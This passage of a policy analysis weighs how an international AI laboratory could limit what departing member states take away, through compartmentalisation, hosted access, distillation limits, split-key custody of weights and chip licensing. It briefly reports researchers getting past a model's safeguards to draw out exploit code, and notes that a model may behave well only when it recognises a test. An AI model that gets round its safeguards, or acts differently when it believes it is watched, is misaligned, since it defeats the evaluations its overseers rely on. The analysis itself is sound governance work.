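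Most of the orders still in force ended on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually stayed secret for much longer than one from 1945. Gross compared how often later patents cited these inventions, allowing for differences between fields and years. Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference was clearest in citing patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed further work but did not stop it permanently.

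Gross also compared firms' patenting before and after the war. Firms with secrecy orders on a large share of their applications became more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from small firms and from those without government contracts. Some may have continued their research and kept the results as trade secrets, which patent records would not show.

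The orders do seem to have kept information from the public. Gross tracked 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents. Words from secret patents became more common than the others in later patents and in books, but only after the orders ended. These word counts measure what people published, so they don't show whether foreign spies had learned of the inventions earlier.

Gross found that secrecy had no clear effect on citations for government research contractors, who could ask permission to share inventions with people who needed them. Staff in a joint laboratory would be more like those contractors than like an inventor who could tell nobody, because colleagues in the same compartment could still talk to each other. The study therefore gives good reason to expect secrecy to cause some delay, but the delay could be much smaller in a divided laboratory.

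### Urenco's closed units and A. Q. Khan

Governments have also kept technology from the countries that use it. Urenco, which operates under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, runs an enrichment plant in New Mexico, and France has a plant that uses the same family of centrifuges. Both plants receive the centrifuges as closed units, an arrangement the industry calls a "black box". The host country gets enriched uranium but does not learn how to design or make the centrifuges.

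The governments needed further agreements to do this. The United States and the three Urenco governments signed one in 1992. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), the United States entered it as an executive agreement, without the Senate's consent. Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and France signed the Treaty of Cardiff in 2005. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Urenco's know-how then moved to a separate technology company, ETC, owned equally by Urenco and the French company Areva. Both owners could use ETC's machines to sell enrichment services.

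If the cooperation ended, a host country would keep the installed centrifuges but would need ETC for new ones. It could take a centrifuge apart and study it, but it would then have to learn how to manufacture one. Closed units therefore give a country a useful service for years while leaving it dependent on the supplier.

Urenco's founders are less dependent because they have the technology. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) argues that the Treaty of Almelo would not by itself stop Britain from using that technology militarily. The treaty forbids commercial use outside the partnership but does not explicitly limit non-commercial use, and its ban on military use does not cover Britain's own national programme. An AI treaty that restricted only the sale of shared methods would similarly leave members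 free to use those methods in their armed forces.

Closed units also do not protect against someone inside the supplier. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 the partner needed German centrifuge documents translated into Dutch. Khan, who could read both languages, spent about two weeks translating them at the Almelo plant, where he saw far more than his ordinary job required.

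Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with knowledge of centrifuge designs and the companies that supplied the parts. He led a Pakistani enrichment programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of attempting to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served the summons.

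Khan did not carry home a complete programme, and Pakistan still needed engineers, money and years of work. But he had gained access to work in separate compartments because somebody needed a translator. A joint laboratory would have many people with similar access, such as the administrators who maintain its computers, as well as AI assistants that write code and search records. If one assistant could read every group's files and answer anyone's questions, members could learn about each other's work without anybody stealing a document.

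### Which stages of AI work can be separated

Some parts of AI development are easier to separate than others. The table is only a rough guide because there is little public evidence on how well frontier AI development works when divided this way.

| Stage | What its staff need to see | What the laboratory could keep from them |
|---|---|---|
| Making and running chips | The size and type of computing jobs | Most training data, methods and results |
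| Preparing data | The data, and results showing which data helped | How others combine and use it |
| Pre-training | The data mixture, the settings and the course of the run | Most details of later training |
| Later training | The model's behaviour and often its weights | Much of the pre-training recipe |
| Evaluation | The model's answers and, for deeper tests, its weights and training records | Most of the recipe if answers are enough |

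Chips are the easiest part to separate because one organisation can make them and another can use them. The training stages are harder to separate because, as David Luan said of frontier models, one group's choices in early training can have unexpected effects on what others can do later. A data team that never learned whether its data had helped would also struggle to choose better data.

A departing state might be able to use public work to fill in the stages it had missed. If its staff had worked only on later training, they could apply what they had learned to a public model such as Kimi K3. If they had worked only on pre-training, DeepSeek's R1 paper would give them a starting point for later training. Dividing the work protects the laboratory's knowledge best where the laboratory is well ahead of what others have published.

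If each stage were given to a single member, that member could cripple the laboratory by leaving. Eight members could instead staff four stages in pairs. A member that left would then take knowledge of only one stage, and its partner could carry on. At least four states would have to pool their knowledge to cover all four stages. This arrangement costs more, though, and it fails if the members trade methods privately.

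### Who must still see the whole

Someone has to decide how the parts fit together and whether the finished system is safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a structure for an American government project that could be adapted for an international one. A board with technical expertise would have to approve major steps such as training a new model. Internal auditors would examine how the project handled risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

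Technical staff would report to all three at regular intervals, whenever the computing used for training rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants an emergency channel and a protected way to dissent, because the people working directly with a model will be the first to know about a danger. In a compartmentalised laboratory, those people would need to know which observations might matter to other groups, or they might see a warning sign and not recognise it.

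The few people who saw everything would be the laboratory's most valuable employees and its greatest security risk. If they all came from the host state, the other members would have to trust it completely. If they came from every member, each government could have a national who knew the whole programme. The laboratory could let them read the most sensitive records only on its own premises, which would stop them from taking files but not from remembering what they had read.

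#### Safety review with partial access

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can find out whether it will help with a dangerous task, but will have more trouble finding out why it refused or whether its developers trained it on the test questions. The model might also behave well only because it recognises the test. Training records and access to the weights can help answer these questions, but they reveal much more of the laboratory's work.

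Reviewers who check only one stage can also miss faults that arise from two stages together. For example, the data team might include descriptions of the laboratory's safety tests in the training data, expecting later training to make the model ignore them. The team doing the later training might not know the descriptions were there.

Five stages form ten pairs. Five reviewers who each see one stage cannot examine any pair in full. If each sees two stages, they can cover at most five pairs, while one reviewer with full access can examine all ten. Reviewers could compare notes, but they would need to know what to ask each other, and free discussion would weaken the compartments.

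Compartmentalisation therefore suits safety review poorly. The laboratory would do better to give a small team from several member states access to every stage, and to limit what they may pass to their governments. The team could report a model's failed test and the change needed without describing the whole training method. Staff would still need enough explanation to apply the change properly, as staff at Oak Ridge did.

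Other members would have to rely partly on the team's judgement, as outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement of Anthropic. A joint laboratory could reduce this reliance by letting each member nominate a reviewer, but every extra reviewer might take the whole method home.

### When members suspect that others know more

A member kept out of part of the work cannot easily tell whether the reason is security or national advantage. British officials faced this problem when they came to the United States in late 1942. The National Counterintelligence Center says the Americans used compartmentalisation as an excuse to withhold information from them, and the two governments negotiated for months before settling what they would exchange.

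They were allies in a war and had a strong reason to continue. Groves's security officers could also ask workers to accept secrecy on faith and out of patriotism. A peacetime laboratory with staff from rival countries could rely on neither. Members that believed they were getting less than others might hold back their best methods or send weaker researchers, and the laboratory would lose some of the benefit of working together.

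The treaty could list the compartments, state why each exists and require the laboratory to publish how many people from each member have access. This count would expose a member that had filled every important group with its own nationals, but it would not detect conversations in the canteen or a host state's secret access to the computers. An independent official could hear complaints about exclusion.

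Members would also have to accept that some differences in their roles were deliberate. A state with people in pre-training would keep much more after leaving than one that ran only the data centres. The laboratory could compensate the second state with more computing time, which it could later withdraw. But if that state had joined mainly to train its own experts, this might not be enough.

### Choosing joint work that reveals little

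Members could avoid much of this by working together only on subjects whose results are safe to share. Cryptographers did this when the United States held an open competition for a new encryption standard. Researchers from several countries submitted designs, tried to break each other's, and published what they found. Two Belgians designed the winner, which was announced in 2000. Nobody could damage the standard by leaving with the method, since it was already public.

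Rivals have also worked together on more sensitive subjects by limiting what they exchanged. From 1994 to 2005, American and Russian nuclear laboratories cooperated on ways to store and monitor nuclear material. They shared procedures and general techniques but not weapon designs. A careful choice of subject does not always protect a project from outside suspicion, however. A similar exchange between American and Chinese laboratories ended in 1999 amid accusations in Washington of Chinese nuclear espionage.

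For AI, members could work on verification and accident-reporting standards, which Bucknall and colleagues judged easier to share, or build data sets for languages that companies neglect. They could also study safety methods on public models, so that a departing researcher would take away little that wasn't already available to others. Results from weaker models might not hold for the most capable ones, so the laboratory would still need to do some research on frontier systems.

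These projects are easy to protect, but they would not give members the economic benefits of a frontier model. A member that left would take little with it and lose little. States that joined to use the best AI would still want access to a frontier model, even if they never learned how the laboratory built it.

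## Hosted access in place of copies of the model

A joint laboratory can run its model on its own machines and give members remote access, or it can give them copies of the weights. The licensed companies or agencies that Belfield suggests would be a middle option, because each would run the model inside a member state. A departing state would be in a very different position under each arrangement.

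### From a remote service to a copy

If a licensed body in the member state runs the model, what happens on exit depends on whom that body obeys. The laboratory can revoke the licence, but the machines are in the departing state, whose government can order the body to keep them running. Unless special hardware can lock the weights, the other members should treat this arrangement as a transfer of the model. While the state is still a member, the arrangement does have an advantage, because the licensed body can apply the laboratory's safeguards and fewer people can access the weights.

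| Arrangement | Who can cut access | How fast | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote service | The laboratory, or the host state by ordering it to | Minutes to hours | Stored answers, and models trained on them |
| Licensed body in the member state | The body or its own government; the laboratory can only stop updates | At once if that government agrees, otherwise not at all | A working copy, if the government takes over the machines |
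| Weight transfer | Nobody outside the state | Not at all | The copy |

A remote service also lets its operator see what users ask. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a state running such a service could copy sensitive data and use it for economic or political advantage. They add that citizens, unlike a company that can change its supplier, cannot opt out of a tax office or hospital that depends on a foreign model. Even an honest operator may want to keep records. Anthropic stores customers' data from its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. A defence ministry would probably want a copy of the model on its own machines for its most secret work, whatever the laboratory offered.

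### Distillation

Users can copy some of a hosted model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Developers ordinarily use the technique to make cheaper versions of their own models. But in February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions too.

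The 16 million exchanges average fewer than 700 per account, which one busy programmer might get through in a few weeks, so limits on each account would catch little. A joint laboratory would know which member each account belonged to and could limit each member's total, but the limit would have to be high enough for a whole country's ordinary use. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each (a guess), the three laboratories collected about 32 billion tokens. A member with the allowance of a billion tokens a day from the earlier example would receive that many in just over a month. The operators would therefore have to recognise distillation from the kind of questions the member asked.

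American developers have tried to prevent distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a "student" model. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, the French government's advisory council on AI, notes in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that Fable 5 slowed itself down when repeated queries looked like distillation. The council also cites the risk of distillation as a reason some users have no access at all. These efforts helped delay Z.AI's flagship model, but they also hinder honest researchers, who often need to ask thousands of similar questions.

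A state that distilled the laboratory's model before leaving would keep the resulting model. To do this, it would need a good model of its own to start from and chips to train it. Each time the laboratory improved its model, the state would have to query it again to keep up. Distillation is therefore slower and less complete than copying the model file, and the state could not continue it after losing access.

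### The suspension of June 2026

The United States showed in June 2026 how fast a host state can end access. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, who used it to find and fix software weaknesses.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

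*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026), a programmer's blog post that takes its title from the company's post, includes the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Users got an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not affect.

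The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software weaknesses. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several less capable models found the same weaknesses and every model tested could write the same code.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. Other departments had not reviewed it, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

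On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", including their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes these partners as major American firms and government agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

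By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Every user got the fix at once, which would have been impossible if foreign governments had been running their own copies of the model. The company also promised the American government wider early access to new models, prompt reports of misuse and computing power for its research, so the host state came out of the dispute with better access than before.

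### Whether access is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers the department relied on. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm knows of no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners.

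The department had never before treated the use of a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

The weights of Fable 5 never left the United States, and users abroad saw only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a "release" of the technology, which the rules require for an export. The department could reply that access amounts to release because users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But engineers can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, and the rules do not treat showing a finished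 program to a foreigner in America as an export.

An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later but gave up none of the authority it had claimed. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the department had tools to limit the spread of their models. A host state can evidently cut access before the legal questions are settled, and other members of a joint laboratory could not count on the host's courts to restore service quickly.

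### How other governments reacted

The order came three days before G7 leaders met in Evian, France. President Emmanuel Macron said there that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the meeting that democracies needed such models to protect critical infrastructure, according to unnamed people cited in ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*.

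The Next Web reports that Keir Starmer's government lobbied for a British exemption over a weekend, and that someone close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. In public, the government said only that it was in contact with Washington and Anthropic, according to Sky News' *Anthropic withdraws access to powerful AI model after US government order* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took the episode as evidence that the country needed more AI capability of its own.

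The European Commission accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected to how it had been treated. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Bertuzzi for *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026). Brussels had been preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals.

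Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Union and several European governments joined the group anyway in late June. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls, not have them imposed. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could, and build around them where they could not.

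Losing access for 19 days did limited damage, partly because older models still worked. But the host had cut off its allies by the same means that the remaining members of an AI agreement would want to use against a departing state.

The risk of an unjustified cut-off also makes staying less attractive, so hosted access is a good reason to stay only if loyal members trust it to continue. In the earlier numerical example, before the transfer of methods, staying was worth 60 and leaving 35. Suppose that all the benefits still to come, also worth 60, were hosted access. If the member saw a one in four chance of losing that access for no good reason, and expected the disruption to cause a further loss of 20, staying would be worth only 40. If the chance rose above about 31 per cent, the member would do better to leave.

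### Iran's share in Eurodif

Iran had a similar experience with enriched uranium. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government acquired an indirect 10 per cent share in Eurodif, a company building an enrichment plant in France with several European partners. Iran lent about $1 billion towards the plant and gained the right to buy a tenth of its output. The plant and the technology stayed in France.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cut back its nuclear programme and stopped its payments. When it later asked for the uranium, France refused. The two countries argued over the loan and the contracts for a decade before reaching a settlement in 1991, in which France repaid the money with interest. Iran remained a shareholder but never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

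For the other partners, the arrangement worked as hosted access should, because a government they no longer trusted could not take the technology home despite its large financial stake in the plant. But Iranian officials have since often cited Eurodif to explain why their country must enrich uranium itself rather than rely on foreign suppliers. This may be partly an excuse, since a government that wanted the option of a bomb would have wanted its own enrichment plants anyway. Still, the case gave Iran an argument that other countries found hard to dismiss. It also shows that owning shares in a joint facility does not guarantee supply when another state controls the site.

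### Whether dependence makes states build their own

Abecassis and colleagues want countries to build AI models together to avoid a choice between "dependency" and "weakness". In their view, countries that rely on an American or Chinese supplier risk being cut off, and those that avoid foreign models to escape that risk fall behind economically and militarily. The memo came out in November 2025, seven months before the suspension confirmed its warning about cut-offs.

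The reaction to the suspension partly supports the argument. Macron promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down, according to Newsday (2026). But promises made in the week of a crisis are weak evidence of what governments will spend, and Bertuzzi notes that European governments were far from agreed on how much they would pay to become less dependent. Buyers may also turn to another foreign supplier. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, and American controls cannot stop their supply.

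Even a joint laboratory made up only of middle powers would not remove the dependence entirely. Abecassis and colleagues accept that it would still need chips sold mostly by American companies, and its smaller members would still rely on the host state.

One reply is that the host depends on the other members too. Belfield points out that American AI relies on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, factories in Taiwan, and companies in Japan and South Korea. Allies could threaten to give these resources to a rival project, so Washington would have to keep most allies more or less content. Belfield also acknowledges that the threat is weaker because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence.

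This mutual dependence did not prevent the cut-off in June 2026. It may have made the cut-off shorter, since access returned within three weeks, but the government's first concession went mainly to American organisations, and the known repairs were technical changes by Anthropic.

Two sides that depend on each other can also do harm at different speeds. A host can end access to a model in an evening. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines, machines already in factories would keep working, and the supply of AI chips might take months or years to fall. Allies would be reluctant to start such a long and expensive dispute over a suspension that might end next week. Threatening to stop sales would be more useful against a host that planned to exclude them permanently.

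### Ways to protect loyal members

#### A guarantee of access

The treaty could give members a right of access. The host would promise not to apply its export controls to the laboratory's service or to its foreign staff. Without the promise about staff, an order like the one in June would shut most of a joint laboratory's researchers out of their own model. Any emergency suspension would need written reasons and would expire after 14 days unless an independent panel renewed it. Under that rule, Fable 5 would have returned on 26 June, five days earlier than it did.

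The guarantee would have to end when a withdrawal took effect, or a state that had left could still claim a right to service. It would also depend on the host's willingness to obey it. A government that believed its security was at stake might break the treaty and pay compensation later.

The laboratory would need to know which member each user belonged to, so that it could cut off one state without the others. Anthropic could not sort its users this way, so an order about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone. This helped allies in one way, because American customers also lost the model, which gave Washington more reason to settle the matter. If operators could sort users easily, a host could cut off foreigners with little harm to itself. Members could guard against this by requiring that any emergency suspension on safety grounds also apply to the host's own users, and that a single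 state be cut off only if it withdraws or is expelled.

#### Several host states

The laboratory could run its model in several countries, so that the others could keep the service going if one host shut its machines down. Belfield lists drawbacks to spreading a computing cluster across countries, including higher costs, lower efficiency and weaker security. These drawbacks matter most for training, when thousands of chips have to work together. Answering requests is easier to divide, since one or two machines can run a whole copy of even a very large model. But the hosts would need spare capacity. If there were three equal sites and any two had to be able to carry the whole load, each of the three could normally use only two thirds of its chips.

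Hosting the model in several states would put the weights on each host's territory. Suppose each host has a 10 per cent chance of leaving and seizing the machines within ten years, independently of the others. With one host, the members have a 10 per cent chance of losing the service. With three, the chance of losing it entirely falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one state leaves with a working copy rises to 27 per cent. Adding hosts therefore protects the remaining members' access but makes it more likely that a departing state keeps a usable copy, unless split keys or secure hardware prevent a host from using the weights alone.

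#### A vote before any cut-off

The treaty could forbid the laboratory to cut off a member unless the other members vote for it, so that their differing interests would protect that member. Belfield compares three voting rules (unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted by money) and thinks the United States would probably reject all three because they risk deadlock or defeat. If votes followed the shares in MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States would have 52 per cent, enough to win a simple majority alone. Under unanimity, one friendly member could keep a departing state's access open, so access should end automatically when a withdrawal takes effect.

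A vote would also be too slow if somebody were using the model to attack a hospital. Operators need the power to block an individual account immediately, and perhaps to suspend a dangerous feature for everyone for a few days. The vote would be for decisions about whole states, and it would bind only the laboratory's staff. The host's police could still enter the building and turn off the machines.

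#### An older model in reserve

Each member could keep an older model to switch to if the service stopped, but it would have to run on the member's own computers, in its own territory. Anthropic's customers did something similar when they fell back on Opus 4.8, but that model also ran under the company's control, so a broader order could have stopped it too.

Switching also takes preparation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to find every program that uses a model, directly or indirectly, and to check their data rules and promises to customers before switching to a substitute. A government would have to do this in advance for its hospitals and tax offices, and test the substitute regularly.

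For many purposes, the reserve could be a freely available model only a few months behind the frontier, and the laboratory would not have to hand anything over. But some governments would not trust a Chinese model with public services, and licences can restrict how a model is used. Abecassis and colleagues say the terms of Meta's Llama rule out most military uses. Governments with these concerns might insist on one of the laboratory's own older models.

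A departing state would keep that model as well, so its quality affects whether leaving is worthwhile. In the example with a one in four chance of an unjustified cut-off, staying was worth 40 and leaving 35. Suppose a reserve prevents the disruption and replaces 20 of the 60 that hosted access is worth. Staying is then worth 50 and leaving 55, so the member would do better to leave. If the reserve still prevents the disruption but is otherwise worth only 5, staying is worth about 46 and leaving 40, so the member would do better to stay. If the laboratory supplies the reserve, it should choose a model that can keep essential services running but is well short of its best.

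## Keeping weights in joint custody

If several member states host the laboratory's model, no single host can end the service, but each has the weights on its territory. Weight custody addresses this problem through arrangements that prevent any state from using or copying the weights on its own.

In the basic version, the laboratory encrypts the weights so that only someone with the key (a long secret number) can read them. The members then split the key among themselves. A state that left with the encrypted file and its own part of the key would have a terabyte or more of data it could not read.

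### How to split a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir uses algebra instead. It takes two points to determine a straight line, so if a secret is hidden in a line and each person holds one point, it takes two people to recover the secret.

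Suppose a key is the number 7, and three states, A, B and C, want any two of them to be able to rebuild it. They do their arithmetic on a clock numbered 0 to 10, so 11 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1.

1. The laboratory picks a random slope, say 5, and draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 5 with each step.
2. A's share is the height after one step, which is 12, or 1 on the clock. B's is the height after two steps (17, or 6) and C's is the height after three (22, or 0).
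3. When A and B meet, they see that the line rose from 1 to 6 in one step, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from A's share gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on the clock.

On its own, A knows only that the line has height 1 after one step. The key could be 0 with a slope of 1, or 2 with a slope of 10. Each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so A has learned nothing about the key, and a faster computer would not help.

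A real key might have 78 digits, but the method is the same. To require six shares, the laboratory uses a curve that takes six points to determine. No share is larger than the key, so each would fit on a smart card.

In this example the laboratory knows the whole key and could keep it. Members can avoid this by creating the key jointly. In *HE-OFT* (2026), a method for adapting a shared model with several parties' private data, each party generates its own share of the secret key, and nobody ever assembles the whole key.

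### Nine founders and six shares

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought would split the encrypted weights among the nine founding members and require two thirds of them to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the same note, suggests Shamir's secret-sharing method. If each founder held one share, any six could decrypt the weights, and any four could prevent this by refusing, because only five would be left.

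The United States and its four English-speaking allies would be one share short. They would need one of Germany, Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea, and those four together could block the rest. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes in the organisation but no more power over the key than New Zealand.

Shamir's method also allows important members to hold several shares, so the United States might ask for shares in proportion to investment. The other founders should refuse, because the United States would hold 78 per cent of the founders' combined 67 per cent stake in the organisation, and proportional shares would let it open the weights alone.

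A founder that left would need shares from five others to open the weights. The remaining eight could still open them together, but any three could now block this by refusing.

The eight could also make the old share useless by issuing new shares. Suppose C leaves the group of three with its share of 0. A and B switch to a new line that starts from the same key but has a slope of 9, so their shares become 5 and 3. If C now combines its old share with A's new one, it gets 2, the wrong key. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive secret sharing*, propose renewing shares regularly, so that a thief must steal enough of them between one renewal and the next.

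Renewal works only if enough of the old shares are erased. If A had kept its old share of 1, A and C could still combine their old shares to get 7. With nine founders, a leaver would need five old shares besides its own, so at least four of the other eight would have to erase theirs. As with deleted weights, they could not prove the erasure to each other. Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) note in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures* that renewal without secure erasure is impossible on ordinary computers, and their alternative requires quantum computing.

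Changing the key as well would protect only files encrypted afterward. A state that had taken an old encrypted copy could still open it with six old shares. The members should therefore renew their shares routinely, before anyone gives notice, and limit who can download even the encrypted file.

### The running model

A model's weights normally have to be readable while it runs, because the chips multiply by them. In Shamir's example, three executives insert their cards into a machine that signs company cheques, and the machine rebuilds the signing key, uses it and destroys it. A joint laboratory's machine would be on some state's territory, and that state's engineers might be able to copy the key or the weights while they were readable.

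This is a serious problem for MacAskill's plan, which is meant to guard against an American takeover but puts half the computing power in the United States. If the laboratory ran its model there every day, the country might not need anyone else's share.

Joint custody is much better suited to models that nobody is running, such as one that the members consider too dangerous to release. It would also suit a reserve model that members might want in case the host cuts off their service. In the earlier example, a good reserve made staying worth 50 and leaving worth 55, because the leaver kept the reserve. If the leaver could not open it alone, leaving would be worth only 35. Staying would still be worth 50, as long as the other members agreed to open the reserve quickly when a loyal member needed it.

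Cryptographers can also compute on data without decrypting it. The parties in *HE-OFT* do this, and need a quorum only to decrypt the result. This takes a lot of computation, so *PrivDNN* (2026) encrypts only the most important part of a network and leaves the rest readable. It then has to test whether a user could retrain the encrypted part. Running an entire frontier model encrypted would be much harder.

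### Secure hardware

Confidential computing is meant to prevent a machine's owner from seeing into a program the machine is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how it works on Nvidia's H100 chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts up, it checks that its basic software is genuine, and can then produce a signed report of its condition. The founders could release their key shares only to chips that produced a satisfactory report. The weights would then be readable inside those chips, but not by the people running the building.

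Researchers with physical possession of the hardware have repeatedly defeated protections of this kind. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, which a host state would be. In April 2026, Ansari thought the technology still needed research and development before a treaty could rely on it. Ansari also repeats a 2025 finding that these protections did not yet cover work spread across several chips, which a model the size of Kimi K3 requires. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would fix this, so that limit may be out of date.

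Protecting weights is harder than enforcing a limit on training. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, whereas extracting a finished model might take only one. They suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. The tests would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one altered device if someone had altered 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if someone had altered just one.

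In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger safeguard that would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor controlling everything going in and out. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, it would wipe its secret keys. Models could leave only in encrypted form, and only approved devices could decrypt them. The design would be public so that every state could examine it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure.

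States that distrust each other could put one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. They think a rise in security costs from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost would be bearable.

A member with sealed devices could use the laboratory's model privately on its own territory without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues consider it an advantage that the supplier could not revoke this access. But it is a drawback for members worried about others leaving the agreement, because a state that left would keep a working model for as long as its devices lasted.

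### Licences and shut-off switches

The remaining members could end that access if the chips needed licences that had to be renewed regularly, like the certificates Belfield describes. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), each licence is a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. In one scheme Ansari reviews, an unlicensed chip would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance. In another, thousands of tiny locks across the chip would each control an essential function. Ten thousand locks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

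Licences could replace the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty that a departing state must hand over or disable its chips. But if a licence allowed a set amount of work, such as three months at full speed, a state that renewed just before leaving could run its chips at quarter speed for a year. A licence that expired on a fixed date would prevent this.

Each licence could require signatures from several governments. Aarne and Petrie discuss a version in which every signatory must approve each update to the chips' rules, and the factory builds the signatories' public keys into the device. A state that left the agreement might then keep a veto over everyone else's chips, unless the others could remove its key. Requiring six signatures out of nine would avoid this.

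Aarne and Petrie also worry that a state could secretly bypass the controls on its own chips and then refuse to sign for anyone else's. One remedy is to let a smaller group extend the existing rules. Another is for chips without a current licence to fall back to a mode that allows ordinary work but not large training runs, so that a diplomatic dispute does not cut off hospitals. They expect the second to be very hard to build into early versions.

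None of this will be ready soon. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began now, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of sealed device in under two years, then add it to existing chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing licences separately from the enclosures, partly to reduce risks sooner.

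The United States may soon require a simpler control. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of its annual defence bill, is meant to detect smuggled chips by tracking their location, and would not let anyone switch them off. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that would give the government up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia told a congressman it could implement the tracking, although its trade association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible".

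MacAskill's shut-off switches would work on whole data centres. If each of the nine founders could act alone and had a 2 per cent chance each year of using its switch by mistake or in a quarrel, the yearly chance of a needless shutdown would be 17 per cent. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce that risk but make it harder to stop a host state that was seizing the machines. In either case, a host that planned a takeover could try to copy the weights first, and switching off the data centre would not delete the copy.

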